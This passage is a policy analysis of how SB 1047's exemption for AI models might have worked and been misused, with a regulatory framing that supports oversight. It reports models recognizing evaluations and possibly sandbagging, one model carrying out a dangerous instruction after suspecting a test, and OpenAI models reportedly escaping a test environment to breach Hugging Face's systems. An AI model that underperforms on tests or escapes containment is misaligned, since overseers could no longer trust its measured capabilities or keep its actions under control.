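This inability argument is strong on elicitation but weaker elsewhere. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited, their tools were fairly simple, and most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for real attacks. Further training on the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out might have made the model more capable. The researchers also worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

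They also warn that if each model is compared only with existing ones, a series of open-weight releases could reach a dangerous level of capability in small steps, none of which looks alarming. SB 1047's rising baseline had the same weakness.

The study also helps show how large the margin for later modification might have to be. For Larch's $150 million model, the June text's 25% limit on fine-tuning would be $37.5 million of compute. OpenAI assumed an attacker with less than $10 million. A developer that copied OpenAI's method would have covered only part of what the bill arguably required, though far fewer attackers could spend $37.5 million.

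Tests like this would be expensive for a regulator or assessor. The $300,000 price given earlier for a 2,000-hour review covered only staff time, and compute on the scale OpenAI assumed could add $1 million or more for each model. Also, few outsiders have a training system as good as a leading developer's.

### Whether a high score means real help

The law is concerned with what people can do with a model, but even a thorough test measures only what the model can do on a task. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how the two are connected in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

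The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Nobody taught the participants the procedures, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, though this difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the procedures, doing better at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

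Hong and colleagues then combined the task results in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was wide, from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

If Larch had submitted this trial with a claim for an exemption, it could have pointed out that models which beat experts on written biology tests hardly helped novices in a laboratory. Participants found YouTube more useful than any single model, and the models often got genetic sequences wrong. A developer that relied only on written tests might give up an exemption it deserved.

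The regulator could reply that the trial was too small to rule out a serious effect. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. SB 1047 gave no number for "significantly more difficult to cause". A 1.4-fold increase may not be significant in the bill's sense, but a 2.6-fold increase probably is, and the trial can't distinguish between the two.

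The trial also tested only one kind of attacker. Someone with years of laboratory training could ask better questions and catch the models' mistakes. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to find, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

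The trial was also too slow to keep up with new models. OpenAI and Anthropic had each released one before it ended in August 2025, and the results weren't published until February 2026. A regulator could ask for trials like this every year or two to check whether written tests still overstate the danger, but it couldn't expect one for each claim.

### Models that recognize a test

An inability argument also depends on the model performing as well in the test as it would for an attacker. That assumption is less reliable if the model can detect that it is being tested.

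*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability by asking 12 models whether each of 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, came from a test. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors.

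*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined the internals of models from four open-weight families and found that larger models distinguished tests from real use more clearly, in a regular pattern. Future models will probably be less likely to mistake a test for real use.

Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognize a test when asked about it, not whether they notice one unprompted or act on what they notice. The evidence about behavior is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots and found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, compared with 39% of the others. Two other open-weight models showed a difference in the same direction. But the runs may have differed in other ways, and suspicion didn't consistently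 change behavior. In one case, a model reasoned that refusing might be the right answer to a test but then carried out the dangerous instruction.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results would have been unreliable.

These examples concern whether a model behaves well, but an exemption depends on what it can do. The argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability isn't weakened if the model behaves better during a test. It fails if the model deliberately performs worse than it can, which researchers have shown is possible. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the frontier models of the time were very unlikely to do this. They suggested fine-tuning as a partial safeguard, because training a model on good solutions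 should bring out a hidden ability. Fine-tuning may not work if the solutions are poor.

Strong elicitation therefore helps whether a low score comes from careless testing or from a model holding back. An assessor should still report how easily models recognize its tests, as Li and colleagues recommend. A regulator could then give less weight to a low score on a test that most models recognize.

### Whether the first models over the threshold would have qualified

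In 2024, supporters of the exemption expected that the first models above 10^26 FLOP would lack hazardous capabilities and that most would qualify for it. OpenAI's later ratings of its own models provide a partial check on that expectation. The company rates models in several areas of risk, using levels that include High and, above it, Critical. In biology, a model is rated High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

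In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, as High capability in biology. It did so as a precaution, without having shown that the system was dangerous. A company that treats a model as High because it can't rule out a dangerous capability would find it hard to swear that it has reasonable assurance the model lacks that capability. Precautionary ratings therefore make exemptions harder to get, even for models that turn out to be harmless.

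The change in cybersecurity was larger. In about 13 months, OpenAI went from rating its best models below High to rating one of them Critical, two levels higher. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that all the models they had evaluated were meaningfully below High. Reuters reported that on August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical. On September 1, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company named Astra its first model at that level.

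These levels don't match SB 1047's definition. OpenAI's High level in biology covers help to novices, while the bill counted help to anyone, including trained scientists. The bill also set a minimum scale of harm and compared the model with exempt and noncovered models. A model that helped a novice produce a small amount of a known toxin might be High without having a hazardous capability, while a model below High might have such a capability if it helped an expert overcome the last obstacle to a much worse weapon. For Astra the difference probably matters less, since it is hard to see how a developer could rate a model Critical in cybersecurity and also swear that it couldn't help with a $500 million attack.

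It is also unclear which models first passed the threshold. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found no public estimate of training compute for 19 of 27 closed systems, including every closed system from 2026 in the sample. If Heim and Koessler's growth estimate is right, the largest models passed 10^26 FLOP in early 2026, months after OpenAI first treated a system as High in biology, and few of the leading models over the threshold would have qualified for an exemption. If some companies passed the threshold sooner, a few models like o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, might have qualified before then.

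The expectation was therefore right for the leading companies for a short time at best. In 2024 the supporters could point to GPT-4, which seemed fairly clearly unable to cause a catastrophe, but they had little evidence about how much would change between GPT-4 and the first covered models.

### Two readings of the evidence

Supporters of SB 1047 expected that the leading models would eventually be unable to get exemptions while weaker models still could. On a hopeful reading, this has now happened. The gpt-oss study supports that reading. Its researchers used OpenAI's own training methods to push a weaker model's capabilities as far as they could, and overall it still didn't surpass o3.

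However, a model can be weaker than the leading models and still be too capable to qualify for an exemption. Suppose ChatGPT agent marked the point at which developers could no longer rule out a hazardous capability in biology. A company a year behind would have reached that point in July 2026, so Fern's new model would not qualify even though it would be much weaker than Larch's. The safe comparison is with the last model that passed a thorough test, and that model falls further behind the leaders every month.

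A more pessimistic view is that even models that pass today will become dangerous as people get better at modifying them. Wallace and colleagues warn that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open-weight models may reach High capability. New techniques, such as the reasoning method behind OpenAI's o1, can produce abilities that tests using older techniques would not have found.

The evidence on how much modification adds to a model's capabilities is mixed. A better setup nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on software problems, while extra training on hacking did almost nothing for gpt-oss. One likely reason is that OpenAI had already used extensive reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss on similar skills, which left less for an attacker to gain. If so, testers can use a smaller safety margin for a model that its developer has already trained heavily, at least against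 known methods, since nobody can measure the effect of methods that don't exist yet.

The hopeful reading is more convincing for closed models, because an exemption can expire and the developer can test the model again with newer methods. For an open-weight model, the margin has to cover everything people will learn to do with it for as long as they keep using it. Suppose a score of 60 on a test marks the dangerous level, a model scores 40 with the best current methods, and better methods add 8 points a year. A closed model would score 48 at its first yearly review and 56 at its second, so its developer could still restore the full duties before it reached 60. An open-weight model would reach 60 after two and a half years, and by then there would be copies on thousands of computers.

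## How exemptions can be misused and what would deter it

A developer can get an exemption its model doesn't deserve because it tested the model honestly but was wrong, or because it looked for loopholes in the law. The June 5, 2024 text of SB 1047, the last version with an exemption, left several loopholes, and a developer could have used most of them without lying.

### Exemptions based on other exemptions

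Fern, the hypothetical company a year behind the frontier, could base its exemption on Larch's. A third company, Sedge, could then base its own on Fern's, and only Larch would have tested anything. Some of the bill's supporters asked what would happen to the later companies if a court struck down the first exemption, a question the text did not directly address.

Under the bill's rule on unreasonable exemptions, Larch and Fern would often have lost their exemptions together. Larch's exemption was most clearly unreasonable if its model was hazardous and someone else had found the flaw in Larch's tests before the model's release. Fern would normally release its model later, so the same flaw would have been foreseeable to Fern too. If Fern's model was also hazardous, Fern would owe the full duties. If it was harmless, Fern would probably keep its exemption because its conclusion was right, although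 a strict judge might object that Larch's model had never properly qualified as a reference.

The harder case is a flaw discovered after all three companies have released their models. None of them acted unreasonably, so they lose nothing under the rule. Under the California Legislature's definition, an exemption applies if a developer "can provide reasonable assurance", so the attorney general could have argued that it lapses once the developer no longer can. But the bill had no procedure for ending an exemption, and Larch had no duty to warn Fern or Sedge.

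Relying on one company's test has an advantage, though. Suppose ten companies have models with the same hidden ability, and a good test misses it 5% of the time. If each company runs its own test and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one wrongly gets an exemption is about 40%. If the other nine rely on the first company's test, the chance is only 5%, but if that test misses the ability, all ten wrongly get exemptions. One dangerous open-weight release may be enough for a catastrophe, so a single thorough test could be safer than ten separate ones.

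The comparisons add their own errors, which will tend to run in one direction because every company wants to find that its model is no stronger than the reference. Suppose Larch's model scores 50 on a scale where 60 is dangerous, and each later company compares its model with the previous company's and understates its own score by 2 points. The fifth company after Larch would then have an exempt model that scores 60. If the law required every company to compare its model with one that experts had tested directly, the error would stay at 2 points.

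### A rising baseline

Under the June definition, a capability was hazardous only if the harm would be significantly harder to cause using only exempt and noncovered models. Each exemption could therefore raise the baseline against which the next model was judged.

Suppose a small group needs 1,000 hours to prepare an attack on a power grid using the best noncovered model. Five covered models then appear, each cutting the remaining time by about 15%. The bill gave no number for "significantly", so assume a court would read it to mean that the attack must take at least 25% longer without the model.

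| Model | Hours the attack takes with it | Extra time without it, using the last exempt model | Extra time without it, using only noncovered models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 850 | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 723 | 18% | 38% |
| 3 | 614 | 18% | 63% |
| 4 | 522 | 18% | 92% |
| 5 | 444 | 18% | 125% |

All five models stay below 25% if the baseline rises, but the attack now takes less than half as long as it did before. With a fixed baseline of noncovered models, only the first would have qualified for an exemption.

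The result also depends on the order in which the models arrive. If Larch had jumped straight to 614 hours, its model would have added 63% and failed. After that, three companies could have reached the same level in small steps, each getting an exemption. Larch could then have argued that its model was no worse than an exempt one.

This reading follows the wording of the definition closely, but a court would have had some room to reject it. The developer also had to show that its model would not "come close" to a hazardous capability, with a reasonable margin for safety. A judge could have decided that 18% was too close to 25% and allowed each model to add only half of 25%, or 12.5%. That would have slowed the drift but not stopped it, since five such increases compound to about 80%. The Frontier Model Division, the state office in the bill, might have done more by tying its guidance to models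 that existed on a particular date.

There is also a reasonable argument for a rising baseline. If anyone can already download the fourth model, restricting the fifth prevents only a small part of the danger. The argument is weaker if the fourth model runs only on its developer's servers, because the state could still impose duties on that developer.

When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption, its staff replaced this comparison with a narrower rule, which excluded harm from information a model provides if the information is publicly accessible elsewhere. They admitted that this didn't deal with information that another advanced AI had originally put online. One model could publish a method and the next could repeat it without the harm counting, so the baseline could still have risen after the exemption was gone.

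### Choosing the benchmarks

To claim an exemption before training, a developer had to compare its planned model's general capability with a reference model's. The bill didn't define general capability, so the developer could choose how to measure it. Suppose Fern expects to score 5 points below Larch on six benchmarks and 10 points above it on four others, which puts Fern 1 point ahead on average. If Fern leaves out one of those four, which could be the one on virology, the average difference falls to zero and Fern qualifies.

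Fern would have had to give the basis for its claim under penalty of perjury, but leaving out a benchmark isn't a false statement if Fern accurately describes the ones it used. Official benchmarks would have removed most of Fern's freedom to choose, but the division's guidance wasn't due until July 2026. Companies would also have trained their models to do well or badly on any benchmarks the division published, so it would have needed to keep some of its tests secret.

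### Copies that count as derivative models

Most of the bill's duties applied only to nonderivative models, and an unmodified copy counted as a derivative model even if the original developer owned it. The committee's staff concluded that a company could avoid most of these duties by training a model and then copying it to different hardware.

The loophole was probably narrower than that. A copy of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP still met the definition of a covered model. The developer of a nonexempt covered model's "nonderivative version" had to provide safeguards before anyone put the model into widespread use, and that developer would still be Larch. The shutdown duty also expressly included copies and derivative models in the developer's possession. Larch's best argument would have been that it had deleted the original and now had only a derivative model, but a judge would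 be unlikely to accept that argument. The committee removed the doubt by making developers responsible for their models and any derivatives they controlled.

Fine-tuning left a bigger gap. Suppose Larch's model is exempt, and a customer fine-tunes it, using 20% as much compute as the original training, until it can help attack a water system. The result is a derivative model, so the customer has no duties as a developer. Larch has no duty to provide safeguards because its model is exempt. The attorney general could argue only that Larch should have taken this modification into account when it claimed the exemption.

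The 25% limit on fine-tuning was also unclear about repeated rounds. If someone added 24% more compute each round and treated the latest version as the "original", three rounds would take a model from 2 × 10^26 FLOP to about 3.8 × 10^26 without it ever counting as a new model. Applying the limit to the total fine-tuning since the first version would have prevented this.

### Risks that nobody else has found

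An exemption was unreasonable only if the developer had overlooked a foreseeable risk or weakness in its tests. The bill listed findings by other developers, official bodies and testing organizations that those bodies had cited. Critics could read this to mean that a risk was foreseeable only after one of these groups had found it.

The text doesn't quite go that far, because it states that a risk is foreseeable "if" someone on the list has identified it, not "only if". A judge could therefore also have counted as foreseeable a flaw that the developer itself had found and ignored.

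A company that avoided looking for problems would be harder to catch. If Larch never hired a virologist, it would have no bad result to hide, and if its rivals kept their findings secret, the state might never learn that anyone had found the problem. A university researcher could publish a report of a serious flaw in Larch's test, but if no official body had cited that university, the publication wouldn't count under the list.

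The timing rule also had gaps. The finding had to exist by the time the developer released the model, so a discovery one day later didn't make the exemption unreasonable. A model that a company used only internally had no release date. Legislators could have closed most of these gaps by asking what the developer knew or should have known, and applying that test for as long as the model was in use.

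### What a false claim would have cost

A court could fine a developer up to 10% of the cost of the compute used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. The cost was calculated from average cloud prices at the time of training. Larch's training run cost $150 million, so its maximum fines were $15 million and $45 million. Until June, the fines were based on the whole cost of developing the model, excluding labor. If Larch had spent another $50 million on data and equipment, the change would have cut its maximum first fine from $20 million to $15 million.

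Whether $15 million is enough to deter Larch depends on what it gains by skipping its duties. Suppose the new model earns $10 million a month. The table shows how likely a fine must be for its expected amount to equal Larch's gain.

| Release brought forward by | Gain | Chance needed with a $15 million fine | Chance needed with a $45 million fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $10 million | 67% | 22% |
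| 3 months | $30 million | Even certainty isn't enough | 67% |
| 6 months | $60 million | Even certainty isn't enough | Even certainty isn't enough |

A real developer might gain less time than this. SB 1047 didn't make anyone wait for approval, and a company with a closed model might need only a few weeks to put safeguards in place. But safeguards can be slow and expensive. OpenAI said the tighter security it introduced for training and testing in 2026 caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The temptation to misuse an exemption would be strongest for a company that wanted to publish a hazardous model's weights, because without an exemption it probably couldn't publish them at all.

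The total could also have been much larger than one fine. A developer with an unreasonable exemption still had all the ordinary duties, and the bill didn't explain how to count violations. If a judge treated five missed duties as five violations, Larch could have owed $15 million for the first and $45 million for each of the other four, a total of $195 million. People harmed by the model could also have sought damages, including punitive damages.

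The court's power to order a model's deletion was potentially the strongest deterrent, since Larch would lose everything it had spent on training. But a judge could order deletion, or issue an injunction, only after death, injury, theft or property damage, or if there was an imminent threat to public safety. A false exemption that had not yet hurt anyone would usually bring at most a fine. The June text listed shutdown orders in a separate paragraph without that condition, so a judge might have been able to order a shutdown earlier.

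Later amendments weakened enforcement further. Zvi Mowshowitz describes the percentage fines in the August version as applying to violations after harm, and Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* says the most significant amendment limited when the attorney general could sue. If the exemption had still been in the August version, a developer could have claimed it falsely and owed no fine as long as nothing went wrong.

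### Perjury and insiders

Developers had to claim the exemption under penalty of perjury, which worried the industry because an individual could go to prison. Supporters replied that perjury cases are rare. According to figures that circulated in 2024, federal prosecutors brought 300 to 400 perjury cases a year out of more than 80,000 criminal cases, or at most about 0.5%. By the same figures, California had nine convictions in 2022 for perjury, contempt and intimidation combined, with none in the Northern District, which includes San Francisco.

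These numbers aren't a good measure of the risk under SB 1047. The Northern District is a federal court district, so the California figure appears to count federal convictions, while state prosecutors would normally handle a false certification to a state office. The numbers also don't include how many people lied, so they can't show how likely a liar is to face charges.

The definition of perjury is a better reason to doubt that it would deter misuse. Under California law, a person commits perjury by stating as true something they know to be false, so an engineer who interprets mixed test results too optimistically hasn't committed it. The bill also didn't specify who had to sign an exemption claim, although it required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign the annual statement for a model without an exemption. The threat of a perjury charge would therefore have deterred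 people from inventing test results, but it would have done much less to prevent careless or selective testing.

Employees were more likely to know about careless testing. Under the June text, a developer had to send monthly updates to anyone who used its anonymous internal channel and, at least once a quarter, share the complaints with directors and officers who had no conflict of interest. The text protected corporate officers as well as employees, and the attorney general could publish a complaint if that served the public interest.

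Protecting employees who report false claims could have made the fines a much stronger deterrent. If it raised the chance of catching a false claim from 20% to 60%, the expected cost of a $45 million fine would rise from $9 million to $27 million. But employees could report only what they had seen. If a company avoided testing for biological risks, they would have no worrying results to report and might not know that skipping the test was illegal.

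### Medical devices and food ingredients

Two older American systems show what can happen when companies rely on comparison or on their own judgment. Many medical devices reach the market because the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, called a predicate, which may itself have reached the market this way. Most of these devices don't need a clinical trial.

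Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen's *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (2011) identified 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 of devices that the FDA believed could cause serious injury or death. Eighty of the devices had come through the comparison route and 21 through the FDA's full approval process. Comparison with an existing product therefore failed to keep out many seriously defective devices. The figures don't show that the comparison route is more dangerous per device, because far more devices use it.

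A later study by Kadakia and colleagues (2023) is closer to the problem of chained exemptions. They looked at devices with the most serious class of recall between 2017 and 2021 and could identify predicates for 127 of them. Of these, 56 (44%) were based on a predicate that also had a recall of that class. The recalled devices were 6.4 times as likely as a matched group of other devices to have such a predicate. This doesn't prove that the predicate caused the later problem, since some types of device are riskier than others. But a recall doesn't automatically stop other manufacturers from using the device as a predicate, or trigger a review of the devices already based on it.

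Small changes can also accumulate across such a chain. In 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the chain behind a metal-on-metal artificial hip that its manufacturer had recalled in 2010. It ran through dozens of earlier devices over more than five decades, and some of those devices had performed badly.

SB 1047's comparison was stricter than the FDA's in one way and looser in another. A new medical device can be more powerful than its predicate, the existing device it is compared with, while a developer claiming an exemption before training would have had to show that its model would be no more capable than the reference model. This should have limited upward drift in capability, at least if developers measured capability well. But FDA staff review a device before the manufacturer can sell it, and an AI developer's claim would have taken effect without prior review. Device failures also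 leave injured patients whom doctors can count, while a dangerous AI model might cause no visible harm until someone used it in an attack.

Food regulation relies even more on the company's own judgment. Under a 1958 law, an ingredient doesn't need approval as a food additive if qualified experts generally recognize it as safe. For decades, companies have been able to reach that conclusion themselves without having to tell the FDA.

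Neltner, Alger and colleagues (2013) examined who made the safety judgment in 451 voluntary notices to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. It was an employee of the manufacturer in 22.4% of cases, an employee of a consulting firm the manufacturer had chosen in 13.3%, and a panel chosen by the manufacturer or its consultant in the other 64.3%. None of the notices relied on a standing panel selected by an independent third party. The study measured conflicts of interest, not whether the ingredients were safe, and it couldn't cover companies that never notified the FDA, whose judgments may have been worse.

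SB 1047 would have avoided the secrecy by requiring every developer to file its claim with the state. But under the food standard, experts can rely on a long history of use, which frontier AI models don't have yet. They can agree that vinegar is safe, for example, because people have eaten it for thousands of years.

### Disputes over developers' own promises

AI companies have already had to decide whether their models fall outside a safety commitment, and some of their decisions have been controversial. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the safety report that usually accompanied its major releases, explaining that it wasn't a frontier model. The month before, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report and said the release was experimental. Google published the report some weeks later. No law required these reports at the time, but both companies had in effect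 exempted their own models.

The first big dispute under SB 53, California's 2025 law, was about a similar judgment. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published safety framework, and OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards against a model going rogue, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law because these safeguards appeared to be missing, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

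OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. In its view, the framework required those safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI also called its framework's wording ambiguous and acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

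The watchdog argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the field at completing tasks on its own. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 1047, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Whoever was right, OpenAI's decision was close to how SB 1047's exemption would have worked. The company concluded that its model lacked a capability, so it did not apply a set of safeguards. It used imperfect tests, interpreted an unclear rule in its own favor and released the model before anyone outside the company could settle the question. The dispute became public partly because OpenAI had published its framework and a safety report. Under SB 1047, the state would have published only summaries of the exemption claims.

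A more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. In late September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI told CBS News that it had strengthened its safeguards, notified the affected organizations and published its findings (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

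California sued OpenAI on November 16, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The accusations include deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", saying OpenAI had chosen to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. A court has yet to decide these allegations. OpenAI had earlier described the attack as a warning shot and promised to spend much more on safeguards.

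This case bears on exemptions because Bonta's office bases its claim of foreseeability on what OpenAI knew, which wasn't on SB 1047's list, and because the attack took place before any release. The case also shows that an exemption wouldn't have protected a developer completely. SB 1047 left other laws in force, so an exempt company could still have been sued for public nuisance or deceptive claims. But Bonta's office didn't sue until four months after the attack.

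### Remedies and their costs

Legislators who want to bring back an exemption could make it harder to misuse, most simply by giving it an expiry date. If exemptions lasted one year, a developer would have to repeat its tests each year with the latest methods or take on the full duties. At the earlier estimates of $300,000 for expert time and $1 million for compute, repeating the tests would cost Larch $1.3 million a year, or less than 1% of the cost of its training run. Nettle, whose model only forecasts the weather, could renew with a short statement that nothing had changed.

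The regulator could also compare the model to a fixed baseline at each renewal, such as the models available when the law took effect. Small increases in danger would then add up in the results instead of going unnoticed. But as the baseline aged, models would eventually fail the comparison even if they gave attackers nothing beyond what they could already download. The regulator could update the baseline every few years after an open debate, so that it wouldn't rise automatically with each exemption.

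Publishing the reasons for each exemption would let rivals and outside researchers look for missing benchmarks and weak tests. It would also help Fern, which needs to know how Larch tested its model. Some details would have to stay secret, because a full account of a biology test could show an attacker which steps a model helps with. A redacted version would still reveal which dangers the developer tested for and how much effort it put in.

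Random audits would raise the chance of catching a false claim. At $1.3 million each, testing three of 15 exempt models would cost $3.9 million a year, compared with $19.5 million for all of them. But audits don't work well with small fines. If a false exemption is worth $30 million and the state audits one claim in five, the fine has to be at least $150 million to cancel the gain, even if the auditors catch every false claim they examine. That is ten times SB 1047's maximum for a first violation by Larch. If the auditors catch only half, the fine has to be $300 million. Because large fines might lead a careful developer to give up a deserved exemption for fear of an honest mistake, the largest should depend on proof that the developer hid results or avoided obvious tests.

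Chained exemptions need an automatic review. Each developer would name its reference model when it filed, and the state would record which exemptions depended on which models. If Larch's model lost its status, Fern and Sedge would hear about it the same day. They could restore their security at once and would have 60 days to test their own models. If ten companies depended on Larch, the tests would cost $13 million, and there might not be enough experts to finish them in time. Requiring direct testing of every reference model would keep the chains short, though it wouldn't reduce the number of companies that relied on a popular model.

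The length of the grace period matters a great deal. When the FDA decided in 2015 that the main source of artificial trans fat was no longer generally recognized as safe, it gave food companies three years to remove it. The EU's code of practice gives an AI developer six months after its reference model loses its status. Both periods are too long for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, and for an open-weight model even a day is too long to prevent copying. If an open-weight model has already been copied, the review could still prompt the state to warn hospitals, water companies and other likely targets about what the model can do.
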